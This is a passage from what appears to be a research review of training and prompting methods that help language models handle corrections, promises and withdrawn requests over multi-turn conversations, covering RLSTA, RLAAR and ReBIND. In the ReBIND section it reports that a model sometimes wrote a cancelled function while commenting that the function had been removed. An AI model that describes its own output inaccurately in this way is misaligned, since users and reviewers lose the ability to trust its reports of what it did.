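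In these tasks, deleting the model's earlier replies may work about as well as training it. When maths answers were scored directly, the MAIGO model reached 79.9%, and the untrained model with its earlier replies deleted reached 78.0%. On tool calls, MAIGO reached 46.8% and deletion reached 54.5%. These figures come from separate evaluations, but deletion seems worth including as a baseline.

### The risk to the model's own promises

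RLSTA, *Found in Conversation* and MAIGO all build their single-turn targets from the user's information alone. This makes sense if the earlier replies are just failed attempts at a maths problem. In the residents' conversation, however, leaving out the model's earlier replies also removes its promise about the email, so the teacher's input contains no reason to wait for confirmation.

Training towards such a teacher could therefore make a model more likely to ignore its own promises, though none of the three studies tests this. There is some evidence that RLSTA doesn't teach a model to ignore all its earlier replies. After training, final replies still closely resembled the previous reply when the history was good, and resembled it less when the history was bad. But this test used maths reasoning, and promises may need different treatment. A simple check would be to test the model before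 and after training on the same conversations, with a promise in the history.

### Rewarding a model for waiting

If reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers and the input doesn't show which turn is the last, a model has little incentive to wait, because a guess might earn a reward while a request for more information earns none.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, address this with RLAAR, which trains the model on a mix of conversations that reveal every shard of the problem and conversations that stop before it is solvable. The model earns 1 point for a correct final answer when the problem is solvable, and 1 point for a final reply containing the word "Abstain" when it is not.

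The conversations get longer as the model improves. Training starts with complete questions and records the average reward $\bar r_0$. It then moves to questions split into two shards, and adds another shard each time the recent average reward reaches $\rho\,\bar r_0$. If $\bar r_0$ were 0.8 and $\rho$ were 0.9, the model would need an average of 0.72 to advance. Starting with long conversations would be inefficient, because the model would rarely earn a reward.

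Li and colleagues report that their score for sharded conversations rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of appropriate abstention from 33.5% to 73.4%. Chen and colleagues compared RLAAR's published results on Qwen2.5-7B with those of their own method, RLSTA, using the ratio of multi-turn to single-turn performance. RLAAR averaged 76.4% and RLSTA 74.4%, with RLAAR ahead on code and database queries and RLSTA ahead on maths and tool calls. The two papers ran their tests separately, so the small difference in the averages is weak evidence that either method is better.

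Rewarding a model for the word "Abstain" doesn't teach it to ask for the detail it needs. Abstaining also doesn't help when the user makes a complete but incorrect request and corrects it later, because the model has no reason to abstain at first.

### Corrections, tracking and withdrawals

RLSTA's results on corrected values are the best evidence that any of these training methods helps a model update its state. RLSTA also helped when the user corrected each wrong value before giving the next, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 54.2% to 60.0%. In a much smaller test of 20 problems, *Found in Conversation* reports that its trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5% when the user gave false values and later corrected them, and 71.0% when the user made no such mistakes. The untrained model wasn't tested this way, so we can't tell whether training helped.

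None of these studies measures relapse. A correction gives the model a new value to use, but when a user withdraws a request for bullets, the model has to stop using them without being given a replacement. A maths score wouldn't detect unwanted bullets, because an answer can be correct and still have them.

Dialogue state tracking comes closer, since the model has to write down the values that currently hold. Ionov, Marshalova and Malykh (2026), in *Call, Reward, Repeat*, trained models for this task with GRPO. They report better results than existing methods on two versions of MultiWOZ, with much less training data from other domains. Models already trained in tool use were often a better starting point, especially small ones. But a model that writes the state correctly may not act on it, as Varshney and Yadav found after SFT.

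### ReBIND: taking the withdrawn instruction out of the prompt

Zhu's ReBIND system handles withdrawn requests without changing the model's weights, as Dokme and Heck's controller does. The benchmark uses 67 Python tasks. The user asks for a function, then for several extra empty functions with particular names, and later cancels one of them. The model writes code only once, at the end.

The model hasn't replied before, so it can't be copying the cancelled function from its own earlier code. Qwen3-8B still relapsed often when there were many requirements. In the delayed condition, unrelated requests come between the requirements and the cancellation.

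| Extra functions requested | Relapse, immediate cancellation | Relapse, delayed cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

When one of eight requests is cancelled, the model must still write seven similar functions, so it may just be completing the list. Adding turns after the cancellation made no detectable difference in conversations of up to eight turns. The model sometimes wrote the cancelled function with a comment saying it had been removed, so its descriptions of its own output are unreliable.

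ReBIND keeps a ledger of active and withdrawn constraints, each paired with a program that checks it. Before the model answers, ReBIND replaces the conversation with a new prompt containing the task and a numbered list of the active constraints. Qwen3-8B had no relapses in 2,968 replies to such prompts.

This result is unsurprising, because the new prompt doesn't mention the cancelled function, so the model would have to invent the same name. But Varshney and Yadav's ledger left the original request in the conversation.

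Zhu also compared the full rewrite with adding a single sentence to the conversation:

| What the model received | Relapse |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 13.5% |
| Conversation and an irrelevant note | 14.0% |
| Conversation and a note about the withdrawal | 8.7% |
| Conversation and a note with a positive replacement | 4.7% |
| Rewritten prompt | 0% |

Notes had almost no drawbacks, but rewriting the prompt lowered the average score by 3.4 points and raised the share of replies that Python couldn't parse from 0.2% to 6.0%. Even if all those replies counted as relapses, the rewritten prompt would still do better than the original conversation. Finishing a task took roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens.

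Much of the benefit comes from knowing which constraints have been withdrawn. In another test, the model could retry after a checker found a mistake. The relapse rate was 25.0% when the checker had no information about the withdrawn constraints and 2.5% when it did. Rewriting the prompt in advance eliminated the remaining relapses.

ReBIND can also estimate a constraint's influence by replacing its text with a neutral placeholder and measuring how the model's replies change. The estimate predicted later relapse with an AUROC of 0.90, but repeated testing raised the cost per task about 15-fold.

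Stronger models may not need these methods to handle simple cancellations. Qwen3-max had no relapses in 600 replies, and Kimi K2.7 Code had none in 594. The ledger's constraints are also supplied ready-made, as in Varshney and Yadav's test. The ledger records only the user's constraints, so the rewritten prompt would omit the model's promise about the email unless developers added promises to the ledger.

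Self-distillation could also use a prompt like ReBIND's for the teacher. The teacher would get only the active constraints and the model's outstanding promises, while the student would get the full conversation, including the withdrawn request. This would train the model to ignore withdrawn instructions, so the prompt wouldn't have to be rewritten every time, but none of these studies has tried it.
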